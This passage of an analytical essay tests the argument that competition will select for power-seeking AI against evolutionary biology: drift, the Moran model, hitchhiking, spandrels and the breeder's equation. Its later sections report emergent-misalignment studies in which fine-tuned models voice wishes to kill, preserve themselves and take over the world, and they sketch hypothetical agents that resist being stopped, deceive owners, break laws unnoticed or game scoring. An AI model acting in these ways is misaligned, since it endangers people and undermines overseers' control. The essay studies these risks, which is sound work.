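This is drift, and it happens even when all variants are equally fit. Suppose five red and five white bacteria each divide once, and a random half of the twenty cells then dies. About two times in three, the survivors will no longer be split evenly. Nothing pushes the proportions back towards five and five, so if the cycle repeats for long enough, one colour will die out.

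### The neutral and nearly neutral theories

According to Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, most biologists in the 1960s reasoned that because genes determine an organism's traits, genes must evolve as traits do, mainly by selection. The geneticist Motoo Kimura set out to overturn this view. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura (1968) used differences between the haemoglobins of humans, horses, pigs, cattle and rabbits to estimate how fast evolution replaces a protein's building blocks. Extended to the whole genome, the rate seemed too high for selection to explain. J. B. S. Haldane had argued that selection can drive only so many replacements in a population at once, because in each one the carriers of the old variant have to die or leave fewer offspring. Kimura concluded that many of the mutations involved must be neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness.

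A second reason was the amount of variation within species. *Molecular Population Genetics* reports that surveys of fruit-fly proteins found more than one common version at 43 per cent of the genes examined, much more than biologists had predicted. If most of these versions are equally good, it is easy to explain why they coexist.

Under the neutral theory, the rate at which new mutations become established also doesn't depend on population size. In a population with N copies of a gene, each mutating with probability u per generation, an average of Nu new mutations arise every generation. If they are neutral, each has the same chance as any other copy, 1/N, of being the one from which all later copies descend. So new mutations become established at a rate of Nu × 1/N = u per generation. Kimura and others took the fairly steady pace of protein evolution as evidence for the theory, because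 mutation rates may well be steady while selection pressures are not.

Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in 1973 to mutations that are slightly harmful or slightly beneficial. What happens to them depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one does. *The Case for Junk DNA* explains that a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when its effect on fitness, s, is smaller than 1/Nₑ. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough boundaries. Selection decides the outcome if Nₑs is far above 10, chance decides it if Nₑs is far below 1, and both matter in between.

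Ohta's version predicts that small populations should accumulate more slightly harmful changes than large ones. Galtier reports extensive evidence for this in plants and animals. Species whose populations are probably small have a higher ratio of established changes that alter a protein to established changes that leave it unchanged. Some DNA that switches genes on and off also stays much the same across rodents but decays quickly in primates, which have smaller populations.

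Kimura (1991), in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, presents the theory as a claim about change at the molecular level, and Kimura accepted that selection produces visible adaptations such as wings and eyes. A tendency to seek power is more like a visible trait than a silent change in DNA, since it affects what a system does and how people respond to it. So the neutral theory is not a reason to think that power-seeking makes no difference to an AI's fitness. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, how far drift shapes visible traits in organisms is poorly understood. But Ohta's comparison of s with 1/Nₑ applies to behavioral variants as well as molecular ones.

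### The dispute over how much is neutral

Population geneticists still disagree about how much of molecular evolution is neutral. Kern and Hahn (2018), in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, declared the theory "overwhelmingly rejected". They point out that Kimura's 1968 calculation overestimated the number of protein-coding sites in the genome about a hundredfold, and that correcting this alone would have removed the conflict with Haldane's limit. Later data also showed that proteins evolve less steadily than Kimura thought.

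Kern and Hahn rely heavily on a test that John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised in 1991. It compares mutations that alter a protein with mutations that don't. If both kinds are neutral, their ratio should be the same among differences within a species as among differences between two species. Beneficial mutations spread quickly, so researchers seldom see them as differences within a species, but they remain as differences between species. An excess of protein-altering differences between species therefore points to selection. Studies using this test attribute about half of the amino-acid changes in fruit flies to selection.

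Seven population geneticists replied in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* (Jensen, Payseur and colleagues, 2019). They object that the fruit-fly estimates are uncertain and mostly concern protein-coding DNA, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the human genome. They also think that Kern and Hahn refuted a version of the theory that its founders never held, since Kimura and Ohta did not claim that every change was neutral.

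Some of this dispute is about what to call the neutral theory. Kern and Hahn agree that neutral mutations are common and that large parts of many genomes have no function, while Jensen and colleagues agree that beneficial mutations sometimes spread. The remaining disagreement is about quantities. Galtier cites estimates of the share of amino-acid changes due to positive selection that range from nearly zero to about 90 per cent, depending on the species, the genes and the method. Galtier thinks the protein data refute the early claim that most of these changes are neutral, but also show beyond dispute that drift matters.

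Both sides accept that selection is reliable when Nₑs is large and unreliable when it is small. They disagree about how often each case occurs in genomes, so resolving their dispute would not settle premise 2. For AI, we would need to know how many lineages compete and how large an advantage power-seeking gives.

### The odds for one new variant

The statistician Patrick Moran proposed a model in 1958 that makes these odds easy to calculate. A population has a fixed number of members, N. At each step one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy takes the place of a member picked at random. Suppose a single new variant appears with fitness r, where the other members have fitness 1. The chance that its descendants eventually take over the whole population is

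(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

A neutral variant (r = 1) that starts with one member in a population of N has a 1/N chance of taking over, since every member is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population.

The formula follows from one property of the model. Whenever the number of copies of the variant changes, it is r times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one. As a result, each additional copy improves the chance of a takeover by less than the previous copy did, by a factor of 1/r. If the first copy brings the chance from zero to x, the second adds x/r, the third x/r², and so on. With N copies the takeover is complete and the chance is 1, so

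x × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

and summing the series gives the formula above.

In a population of 10, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage (r = 1.01) has a chance of about 0.105 of taking over, compared with 0.100 for a neutral variant, so the advantage makes little difference. In a population of 10,000, the same variant's chance is about 0.0099, roughly a hundred times the neutral variant's 0.0001. But even in a population of 10, a 50 per cent advantage (r = 1.5) raises the chance to about 0.34, more than three times the neutral figure.

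These cases fit Ohta's rule. Multiplying N by the advantage gives 0.1 in the first case, 100 in the second and 5 in the third.

Even in the large population, the variant with a 1 per cent advantage dies out 99 times in 100, usually while it is still rare. Selection still works there because large populations produce many mutations, so a variant that dies out will probably arise again. In the small population, even a variant with a 50 per cent advantage has a two-in-three chance of dying out.

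### How many AI lineages compete?

None of these population geneticists extrapolates Moran's model to AI, and the fit is rough because AI companies differ in size and their number isn't fixed. The model still helps show which population size, N, matters.

A popular AI model may run as millions of copies, but their fates are not independent. If the developer retires the model or goes bankrupt, all the copies can stop together, so good and bad luck do not average out across them. The N in the formula is therefore closer to the number of competing lineages than to the number of copies. Similarly, *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that a species' effective population size is typically much lower than the number of individuals in it.

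Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. If N is about 10, then by Ohta's rule chance will largely outweigh any advantage well below 10 per cent. Nobody has measured whether power-seeking adds to an AI's fitness, or by how much. The earlier example of an agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it used an invented gain of 20 per cent per task. If that became an equal advantage in fitness, with no penalties to offset it, the agent's chance of taking over the population would be about 0.20, which is twice that of a neutral variant but still low.

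This concerns a variant that appears only once. Power-seeking could arise repeatedly, but it would then reliably prevail only if its advantage were substantial. If new variants appear one at a time, each dies out or takes over before the next arrives, and changes towards power-seeking are as common as changes away from it, then in Moran's model the population spends r^(N−1) times as long with the favoured variant as without it. With N = 10 and an advantage of 1 per cent (r = 1.01), the favoured variant prevails about 52 per cent of the time. With an advantage of 50 per cent (r = 1.5), it prevails about 97 per cent of the time.

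Selection might also act outside the population of frontier developers. Thousands of businesses build their own agents from the same few models, with different instructions, tools and memories, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. If people copy the agents that do best, the population size N may be in the thousands, and small advantages will matter. But this selection would mostly be among ways of setting up a model, and the next model a developer trains need not inherit the result.

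Selection inside training is less exposed to chance. Reinforcement learning typically averages each adjustment of the network over many attempts at a task, so even a slight difference in reward can have a consistent effect. Luck still affects which behaviours a network tries. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible within training, fairly plausible among large numbers of agents, and least plausible among frontier developers, where Hendrycks's story of companies and countries outcompeting each other depends on it.

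### Spreading with a winner

A trait can also become common because its lineage succeeds for another reason. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. When a beneficial mutation spreads, it carries neighbouring DNA with it, including mutations that have no effect or are slightly harmful. Sexual reproduction limits this by reshuffling the DNA of two parents, but where reshuffling is rare, much larger blocks of DNA are inherited together.

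Experiments with yeast show hitchhiking directly. R&D World reports that Princeton University researchers followed 40 populations for 1,000 generations and found that about five to seven mutations, rather than one, were behind a lineage's success. Alongside these useful mutations were hitchhikers that made no apparent contribution to fitness. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* suggests that hitchhikers can be harmful. In yeast, mutations that affect growth rate overwhelmingly reduce it, mostly by very small amounts, and they are common enough that they may significantly burden evolving lineages.

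Traits seem likely to hitchhike easily in AI models, although this is an inference from genetics. A company that copies a model copies all of its weights. If customers choose the model because it is the best programmer, they also get its manner of speaking, its political leanings and any tendency it has to resist correction. These traits need not be linked to programming skill except by being in the same model, which is what distinguishes a hitchhiker from a by-product. If three out of ten lineages have a tendency that doesn't affect success, the chance that the winner has it is three in ten.

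Developers can break such links. A rival may learn how the winner trained its model to program and apply that method to its own model, without copying the winning model's other tendencies. Sexual reproduction has roughly the same effect on linked genes. The links are harder to break if the rival trains on the winning model's outputs, which may pass on other tendencies along with the skill.

Chance has more lasting effects when an early lead makes further success easier. A company that is slightly ahead attracts more users, who bring in revenue and data that help it build the next model. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, the order in which the first few customers happen to arrive can lock the market into one technology, even if another is better.

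A simple urn model shows how strong this effect can be. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After many draws the share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Half the time, one colour ends up with more than three quarters of the balls, although neither had any advantage at the start. The first few draws have the most influence on the final share, because one more ball hardly changes the proportions once the urn holds a thousand.

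Lock-in differs from ordinary drift because the leader becomes fitter than its rivals. But that fitness comes from its lead, not from the traits its AI had when the race began, so someone who looked only at the result might mistakenly credit those traits. A large enough difference in quality, or a well-placed competitor, can still overturn an early lead, as happened when Chrome overtook Internet Explorer.

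### When the environment keeps changing

Selection can also fail to establish a useful trait because the trait stops being useful before it can spread through the population. In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025), Jianzhi Zhang and three colleagues argue that this happens very often. "Antagonistic pleiotropy" here means that a mutation that helps in one environment is harmful in another.

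Zhang's group began with experiments in which researchers had made many mutations in genes of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* and measured how fast the mutants grew. According to *A new theory of molecular evolution* (2025), a press release from the University of Michigan, more than 1 per cent of the mutations were beneficial, orders of magnitude more than the neutral theory allows. At that rate, over 99 per cent of the mutations that become established should be beneficial, and genes should evolve far faster than they do. Zhang proposes that the environment usually changes before a beneficial mutation can take over. Over long periods, most of the changes that become established are neutral, even though selection acted throughout.

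To test this, the group let some yeast evolve for 800 generations in a constant environment and moved other yeast through ten growth media, switching every 80 generations. Far fewer beneficial mutations became established in the changing environment.

In the reviews the journal published with the paper, one reviewer noted that the mutation data came from very artificial environments, and another that leaving out essential genes would make beneficial mutations look too common. Zhang and colleagues answered that fewer than a fifth of the genes in either species are essential, too few to change the result much. Two reviewers pointed out that the idea of populations chasing a changing environment was not new. The experiment supports the claim that change hinders beneficial mutations, but it cannot show how often natural environments change at the required pace. One reviewer, Olivier Tenaillon,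 stressed the importance of that pace, because beneficial mutations have time to take over if change is slow and barely begin to spread if it is very fast.

The same question of pace arises for AI, though Zhang's group does not discuss it. Leaving chance aside, a variant with a steady advantage of 1 per cent per round of selection needs about 440 rounds to grow from a tenth of the population to nine tenths, while one with an advantage of 50 per cent needs about 11. At four new versions a year, that is 110 years for the first and less than three for the second. Customers' demands, regulations and the technology itself will almost certainly change over 110 years, so a small advantage may well reverse before it has much effect.

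Power-seeking may be less vulnerable to this than most traits. If Bostrom is right that resources are useful for many goals in many situations, a change of market or product would not remove their value. But people's responses could change quickly. Hidden power-seeking might be an advantage for years, then become a serious handicap after one widely reported incident leads customers and governments to look for it.

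### How drift establishes harmful traits

Drift weakens selection against dangerous traits just as much as it weakens selection for them, so it would be a mistake to find this reassuring.

The geneticist Michael Lynch uses this point to explain why animals and plants have larger, more cluttered genomes than bacteria. Their genes contain introns, stretches that the cell has to cut out of a gene's RNA copy before using it, and much of the rest of the genome consists of repeated sequences. Each extra piece is a slight burden because it gives mutations another place to do damage. Lynch argues that bacterial genomes have stayed lean because bacterial populations are so large that selection removes even slight burdens. In the much smaller populations of animals and plants, he thinks, selection was too weak to remove the extra pieces, so they accumulated.

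The evidence for Lynch's account is mixed. Galtier notes that population size predicts genome size poorly among bacteria and similar organisms, and that studies of animals and plants have given conflicting results. One possible reason is that genomes grow in several ways. A small insertion may be nearly neutral, but doubling the whole genome can greatly affect fitness, and then population size matters much less. The evidence better supports a broader version of the idea, that species with small populations have less precise machinery for copying and reading genes.

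Drift can also create a feature that selection then maintains. *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function* (Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski, 2021) explains this process, called constructive neutral evolution, with two imaginary proteins. The proteins happen to bind to each other, which stabilises both but at first makes no difference to the organism. Mutations that would have made either protein unstable on its own now do no harm, and some become established by chance. After several such mutations, each protein needs the other to remain stable. Losing either one would now harm the organism, so selection preserves a partnership that it did not originally favour. Going back would require undoing the mutations in a suitable order, which becomes less likely with each additional mutation.

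Brunet and colleagues suspect that much of the spliceosome, the molecular machine that cuts out introns, arose this way. It has more components than the ribosome, which builds all of a cell's proteins, yet it appears to be no faster or more accurate than the simpler system that probably preceded it. They admit that nobody knows how much of the cell's complexity arose this way.

Something similar could happen in an organisation that uses AI, although Brunet and colleagues write only about biology. Suppose a company has an agent process its invoices, and the staff who used to do this move to other work. Programmers write other software that relies on the agent's peculiar way of labelling payments, and a second agent learns to correct its usual mistakes. None of these steps makes the first agent better, and the agent did nothing to bring them about, but after a few years the company can't remove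 it without great disruption. Hendrycks treats this kind of entanglement as a form of self-preservation that selection would favour. But it can also build up by accident, and would then protect whatever other tendencies the agent had, including harmful ones.

Moran's formula shows how much less selection protects a small population from harmful variants. Suppose customers dislike power-seeking systems, which gives those systems a fitness of 0.9. In a population of 100, the chance that one new power-seeking variant takes over is about three in a million. In a population of 10, it is about 0.06, more than half the chance of a neutral variant. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* gives a similar formula for genes, in which the chance of establishing a harmful mutation falls exponentially as the population grows. An industry with few developers therefore can't rely on the market to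 remove a tendency that customers mildly dislike.

If the market neither rewards nor penalises power-seeking, whether it prevails depends entirely on how often it arises. Similarly, in Kimura's theory, neutral variants become established at the rate at which they appear. If a third of newly trained lineages were power-seeking, whatever their predecessors were like, power-seeking would prevail about a third of the time in the long run.

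## By-products: traits that come along with what was selected

Premise 3 of the selection argument is that selection can act on power-seeking by itself, not only on a package of traits that includes it. This would be false if power-seeking were purely a by-product, a trait that exists because it comes with a favoured trait, not because selection favoured it. A by-product is more closely linked to the favoured trait than a hitchhiker is, because whatever produces the favoured trait also produces the by-product. A rival who develops the favoured trait independently will therefore tend to get the by-product as well.

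### Spandrels in buildings and bodies

Gould and Lewontin wrote that a visitor to St Mark's might suppose the architecture was there to display the mosaics in its spandrels, because they fit so well. In each of the four spandrels, an evangelist sits above a man who represents one of the biblical rivers and pours water into the narrowing space at the bottom. The fan vaults of King's College Chapel in Cambridge also leave a row of gaps along the middle of the ceiling. Artists decorated these gaps with Tudor roses and portcullises, but nobody thinks the vaults exist to display them.

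One of Gould and Lewontin's animal examples is the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. Boston's Museum of Science suggested on a label that the legs helped the animal get up after lying down. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, so the shrinkage needs explaining, and it probably came with the enlargement of the head and hind legs. Palaeontologists can test that idea by studying how body parts scale with one another.

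Experiments on mice provide more direct evidence, because selection for body size alone also changed brain size, by about 0.35 per cent for every 1 per cent change in body size. The ratio is typically about the same between large and small adults of any one warm-blooded species. So biologists probably don't need to explain separately why a larger individual benefits from having a brain that much larger, although Gould once tried to.

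The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher found an even clearer case in molluscs. The same pattern of diverging lines recurs in their shells as ridges, grooves, bands of colour and variations in the mineral. In many clams the colours are hidden during life, because the animal lives buried in sediment or an opaque outer layer covers the shell. Seilacher thought that the pattern arises from the way the shell grows. A few species do benefit from it. In one flattened clam, it forms translucent windows that let light reach the algae living inside. Someone who studied only that clam might well conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

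### Exaptation

The windows are useful, but selection for letting in light does not explain why shells have the pattern. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noticed that biologists had no word for such features and proposed one. An exaptation is a feature that now increases fitness but that selection did not build for its present role. They called a by-product with no use a nonaptation, which becomes an exaptation if it later proves useful.

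A simple example comes from Darwin. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull help its head pass through the birth canal. Darwin accepted that the gaps might be indispensable for this, but he declined to call them an adaptation for it, because young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too.

Not every exaptation began as a by-product. On one common account, feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, then helped them to catch insects, and only later made flight possible. Gould and Vrba did not vouch for this account, but they said that finding a small, running dinosaur with feathers that was ancestral to birds would settle part of it. In the 1990s, palaeontologists in China began to find feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. Feathers also illustrate what Gould and Vrba call secondary adaptations, which are refinements that selection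 makes to a feature for its new role.

Female spotted hyenas show how easily a trait's present use can be mistaken for the reason it evolved. Their external genitals look almost exactly like a male's. The zoologist Hans Kruuk observed that hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet after time apart. He could think of no other purpose for the female's anatomy and suggested that it had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba pointed out that high levels of male hormones would produce the same anatomy automatically. Selection might have favoured those hormones because they made females large and dominant.

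In 1979 two researchers measured the hormones and found that levels in female spotted hyenas were as high as in males, while females of two related species, which are not dominant and lack the unusual anatomy, had much lower levels than their males. This is what one would expect if the anatomy were a by-product, but Gould and Vrba concede that selection might instead have favoured the anatomy, with size and dominance as the by-products. We cannot tell which of two traits selection favoured just from knowing that they go together.

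Exaptation matters to the selection argument because selection can later favour a tendency that gave no advantage when it first appeared. Gould and Vrba write only about organisms, so applying the idea to AI is an inference. Suppose that training agents to persist at long tasks also makes them reluctant to stop when someone tells them to. At first this reluctance is a nuisance. Later, in companies that rarely check their agents, it keeps the agents running, so selection begins to favour it and can also refine it.

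### The dispute over St Mark's

The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized the architectural example in *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996). He pointed out that the structures at St Mark's are properly called pendentives, and that they are one of several ways to connect a dome to the arches below. A spandrel is inevitable if the word means whatever fills the space, but only because the builders have to put something there. If it means the pendentive, it is probably the best engineering solution to the problem rather than an inevitable by-product.

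Dennett also made an engineering mistake, which he admitted. He had described the choice of pendentives as aesthetic, but the engineer Robert Mark showed that it was also structural. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, explains that pendentives carry the weight of the dome to the columns, and that heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. The alternatives Dennett suggested would have worked only for much smaller domes. Steadman adds that Gould and Lewontin would have been right about spandrels in the ordinary sense, the flat triangles left over when an arch stands in a rectangular frame.

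Dennett's more important reply is that the mosaics show one adaptation exploiting an earlier one, which doesn't undermine adaptationism. Many by-products in biology don't undermine it either. If *Tyrannosaurus* had small front legs because selection favoured a large head, then selection still explains the legs, even though their small size had no benefit of its own. This is a good defence of what Godfrey-Smith calls explanatory adaptationism, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict a trait from its advantages. In that case, a forecaster who asked only whether short front legs would be useful to a large predator would have missed the selection for a large head that produced them.

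### The breeder's equation

Breeders need to predict side effects of this kind, and biologists have an equation for doing so. The multivariate breeder's equation, also known as Lande's equation after the biologist Russell Lande, is

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is the direct selection on each trait, or how much relative fitness changes with that trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation, with the variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits in the other entries.

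*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains that each trait's response to selection has two parts. The direct part is the trait's own variance multiplied by the selection on it. The indirect part is the sum, over all other traits, of the trait's covariance with each one multiplied by the selection on that one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traits are capability and power-seeking. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6, so more capable systems tend to seek more power. Competition favours capability (+0.5), while buyers mildly dislike power-seeking (−0.1). Then

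change in capability = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.44

change in power-seeking = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.20

Power-seeking increases even though buyers select against it, because they select much more strongly for capability, which comes with it. To hold power-seeking steady, they would have to triple their selection against it, to −0.3, and capability would then rise by only 0.32. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, which applies the equation to red deer, describes this effect geometrically, with G turning the response away from the direction in which average fitness would rise fastest.

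Now suppose that the covariance is −0.6, perhaps because agents that pursue influence neglect their tasks, and that competition slightly favours power-seeking (+0.1). Capability again rises by 0.44, but power-seeking changes by −0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.20, so it becomes less common even though competition favours it.

The selection term in Price's equation would not show what happened in either case. With perfect inheritance, that term is +0.20 for power-seeking in the first example, because power-seeking systems spread faster on average. Only β shows that power-seeking itself slowed their spread.

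Premise 3 is a matter of degree, because how far selection can separate two traits depends on how strongly they are correlated. If the correlation between capability and power-seeking is 0.6, 64 per cent of the variance in power-seeking is unrelated to capability (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), so buyers who cared enough could find capable systems that seek little power. If the correlation were 1, power-seeking would always rise with capability, and there would be no such systems.

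Applying the equation to AI is an extrapolation. An important difference from biology is that developers can change the covariance by adopting a new training method, so a value measured in one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Was the chin selected for?

Researchers can also run the equation backwards, using how much each trait changed and how the traits vary together to estimate the direct selection on each. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) did this for the chin, another of Gould and Lewontin's examples. Humans are the only primates with a chin. Gould and Lewontin had argued that it is not really a separate thing, since it results from two regions of the lower jaw growing at different rates.

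The team measured 532 skulls and their lower jaws from 15 kinds of ape, including humans, and used the family tree to estimate what the common ancestors looked like. On the human branch, after it split from the chimpanzee branch, skulls and jaws had changed much faster than expected from drift, so selection had acted on them. But of nine measurements at the front of the jaw that relate to the chin, only three showed direct selection in the expected direction. Three showed no significant selection, and three had changed in the opposite direction from the one selection favored.

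The same thing happened elsewhere in the jaw. The jaw became wider at the back molars although selection favoured narrowing, and the row of back teeth became shorter although selection favoured lengthening. These two changes correspond to the two halves of the invented example above.

The team concludes that the chin is largely a by-product of smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull that came with walking upright. However, they estimated the ancestors' measurements from living apes rather than fossils, and they used the way measurements vary together in living animals because nobody has the genetic covariances. The nine measurements also cover the front of the jaw in all apes, not only the chin. Still, the study tests a by-product hypothesis against both selection and drift, and Gould and Lewontin had complained that biologists seldom did this.

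### The farm foxes

The best-known example of by-products is a Russian experiment on foxes, though it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In the 1950s Dmitri Belyaev and colleagues began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing parents only by how tame they were towards people. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, within six generations some foxes were wagging their tails and had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. The breeders had not selected for any of these traits. Many domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in similar ways, which biologists call the domestication syndrome, and the experiment seemed to show that the whole set of traits comes with tameness.

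In 2019 Lord and colleagues challenged this account. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts their objections that Belyaev's foxes came from farms, not the wild, and that the founders already had features that people later attributed to the experiment. There were also few founders, so any unusual features they carried could have become common through drift. Lord and colleagues also found no species with published evidence that met their criteria for the syndrome.

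The farm stock had a long history. *Fear and Foxes* reports that some of its ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where foxes had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between the skulls of wild and farmed foxes than between those of Belyaev's tame foxes and farmed foxes not selected for tameness. The samples were small, but they suggest that much of the change in the skull happened before the experiment began.

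Melinda Zeder, one of the experiment's defenders, argued that signs of the domestication syndrome in the founders can't be evidence that the syndrome doesn't exist. She is right, because farmers had already been breeding foxes that could cope with captivity, and the earlier changes might be by-products of that. But her argument doesn't rescue the claim that Belyaev's selection for tameness produced those changes.

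Researchers have also repeated the experiment with wild rats, which avoids the objection about farm stock. *The domestication of the larynx* lists side effects in the rats' behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry.

*The neural crest cell hypothesis* accepts that such experiments produce real side effects but warns that these may appear even if different genes affect tameness and the other traits. None of these works discusses AI, but similarly, two traits may occur together in every leading model because the models inherited both from a shared ancestor, not because the same training produces both.

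### Emergent misalignment

The clearest AI example of an unwanted by-product is emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow task makes a model's behaviour worse in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, on questions unrelated to code, the model gave answers expressing a willingness to kill people, a desire to preserve itself and plans to take over the world. The training examples contained nothing of the kind. A control model that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

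The size of the effect depended on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, including some about power-seeking and self-preservation, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

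GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the other 12 models, only two did so in both training runs and three more in just one. The two that did so in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters. In the larger, DeepSeek-V3.1, the version trained on insecure code scored 3.1 points lower than the version trained on secure code in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other. The effect is therefore real but far from universal, and all these results concern what models write in response to prompts, not what they do when they have tools and a task.

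In the terms of the breeder's equation, the training did not select directly for malice. Malice increased because, in these models, it went together with writing insecure code. The equation is only an analogy here, since imitating examples is not the same as competition between AI systems, but in both cases a trait can increase because it goes together with one that is selected.

The leading explanation for why the two go together is that both belong to a character that the model can play. OpenAI researchers looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that artificially turning up one feature was more effective at making the original model misaligned than turning up any other. In GPT-4o's initial training text, this feature was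 most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a different character to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Turning up single features made aligned models misaligned in as many as 62 per cent of cases, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and the behaviour changed as a result. They also searched a million web documents for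 the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

On this explanation, the covariance comes from human writing. Characters in stories who secretly sabotage someone's work tend to be bad in other ways too, so an AI that learns to act like them in one way comes to resemble them in others. This fits Anthropic's persona selection model.

### Can developers separate the traits?

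Whether the link is loose or tight matters most for premise 3, and the evidence on this is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it had usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by the last copy that showed no misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model learned about the task. In the other two, the models kept 75 and 87 per cent.

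Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating the two. They varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task, looking for models that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. They also report that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so part of the result depends on what the model was like before that training.

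The two findings may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein accept slightly lower performance on the task in return for better alignment, while Zhang's group compared models that had learned the task equally well. If they are, developers can avoid most of the by-product by giving up the last few per cent of performance. That is a small sacrifice for a careful developer, but when rival models are nearly equal, those few per cent may determine which one customers choose.

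Developers can also weaken the link by changing the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite inoculation prompting, which cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent. Prompts designed to bring out the behaviour could still restore much of it, so a by-product may remain in the model even when ordinary tests no longer detect it.

### A useful by-product

By-products can also be valuable. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses a mathematical model in which the human brain is a by-product. In it, each female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, and skills let her obtain more energy. The model reproduces many features of how brain and body size evolved in our lineage and how they develop as individuals grow up in six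 human and related extinct species.

Yet the model includes no direct selection for large brains. Survival is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles. Brains become larger over evolutionary time because development ties brain size to follicle numbers.

This result depends partly on the model's assumptions, which allowed direct selection only on follicles. It also depends on a technical sense of "by-product", in which a benefit is indirect whenever it works through another trait. Brains in the model help to fuel reproduction, because skills bring in energy, and many people would call that being useful. Power-seeking could spread in the same way. If acquiring resources made an agent better at its tasks, and buyers cared only about the tasks, there would be no direct selection for acquiring resources, but agents that did it would still prevail.

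### Power-seeking that nobody selected

These cases weaken the inference that a trait will be common because competition favours it. In Hendrycks's story, one agent's owner has told it only not to get caught breaking the law. Its willingness to break the law unnoticed may be profitable. But training an agent to do this might also make it deceive its owner, much as training on insecure code made some models deceptive about other things. If owners then abandon such agents, the trait will stay rare despite its advantage.

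For the same reason, we can't infer from a lack of demand for power-seeking that it will be absent. Buyers who dislike it may still get more of it with every new model if it comes with something else they want, as in the first numerical example. Gould and Lewontin's critique therefore counts as much against this inference as against Hendrycks's prediction.

It also suggests a version of the selection argument that does not need premise 3, though neither Hendrycks nor the biologists put it this way. Competition favours capability, power-seeking comes with capability, and so power-seeking spreads whether or not it is an advantage. This version needs evidence of a positive covariance between capability and power-seeking, and emergent misalignment provides only a little. Models trained to write secure code learned a useful skill without the hostility that came with training on insecure code,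 although such training can make a model's behaviour slightly worse. On that evidence, greater capability does not by itself make a model seek power.

Competition rewards whatever scores well on the tests that developers and buyers use, so it will reward cheating where those tests can't distinguish it from good work. Broader misalignment may come along with the cheating. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training models to exploit flaws in how their work was scored also produced emergent misalignment, even though the training examples contained nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in the two smaller Qwen models that Taylor's team tested.

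## Constraints: whether power-seeking designs are available to be selected

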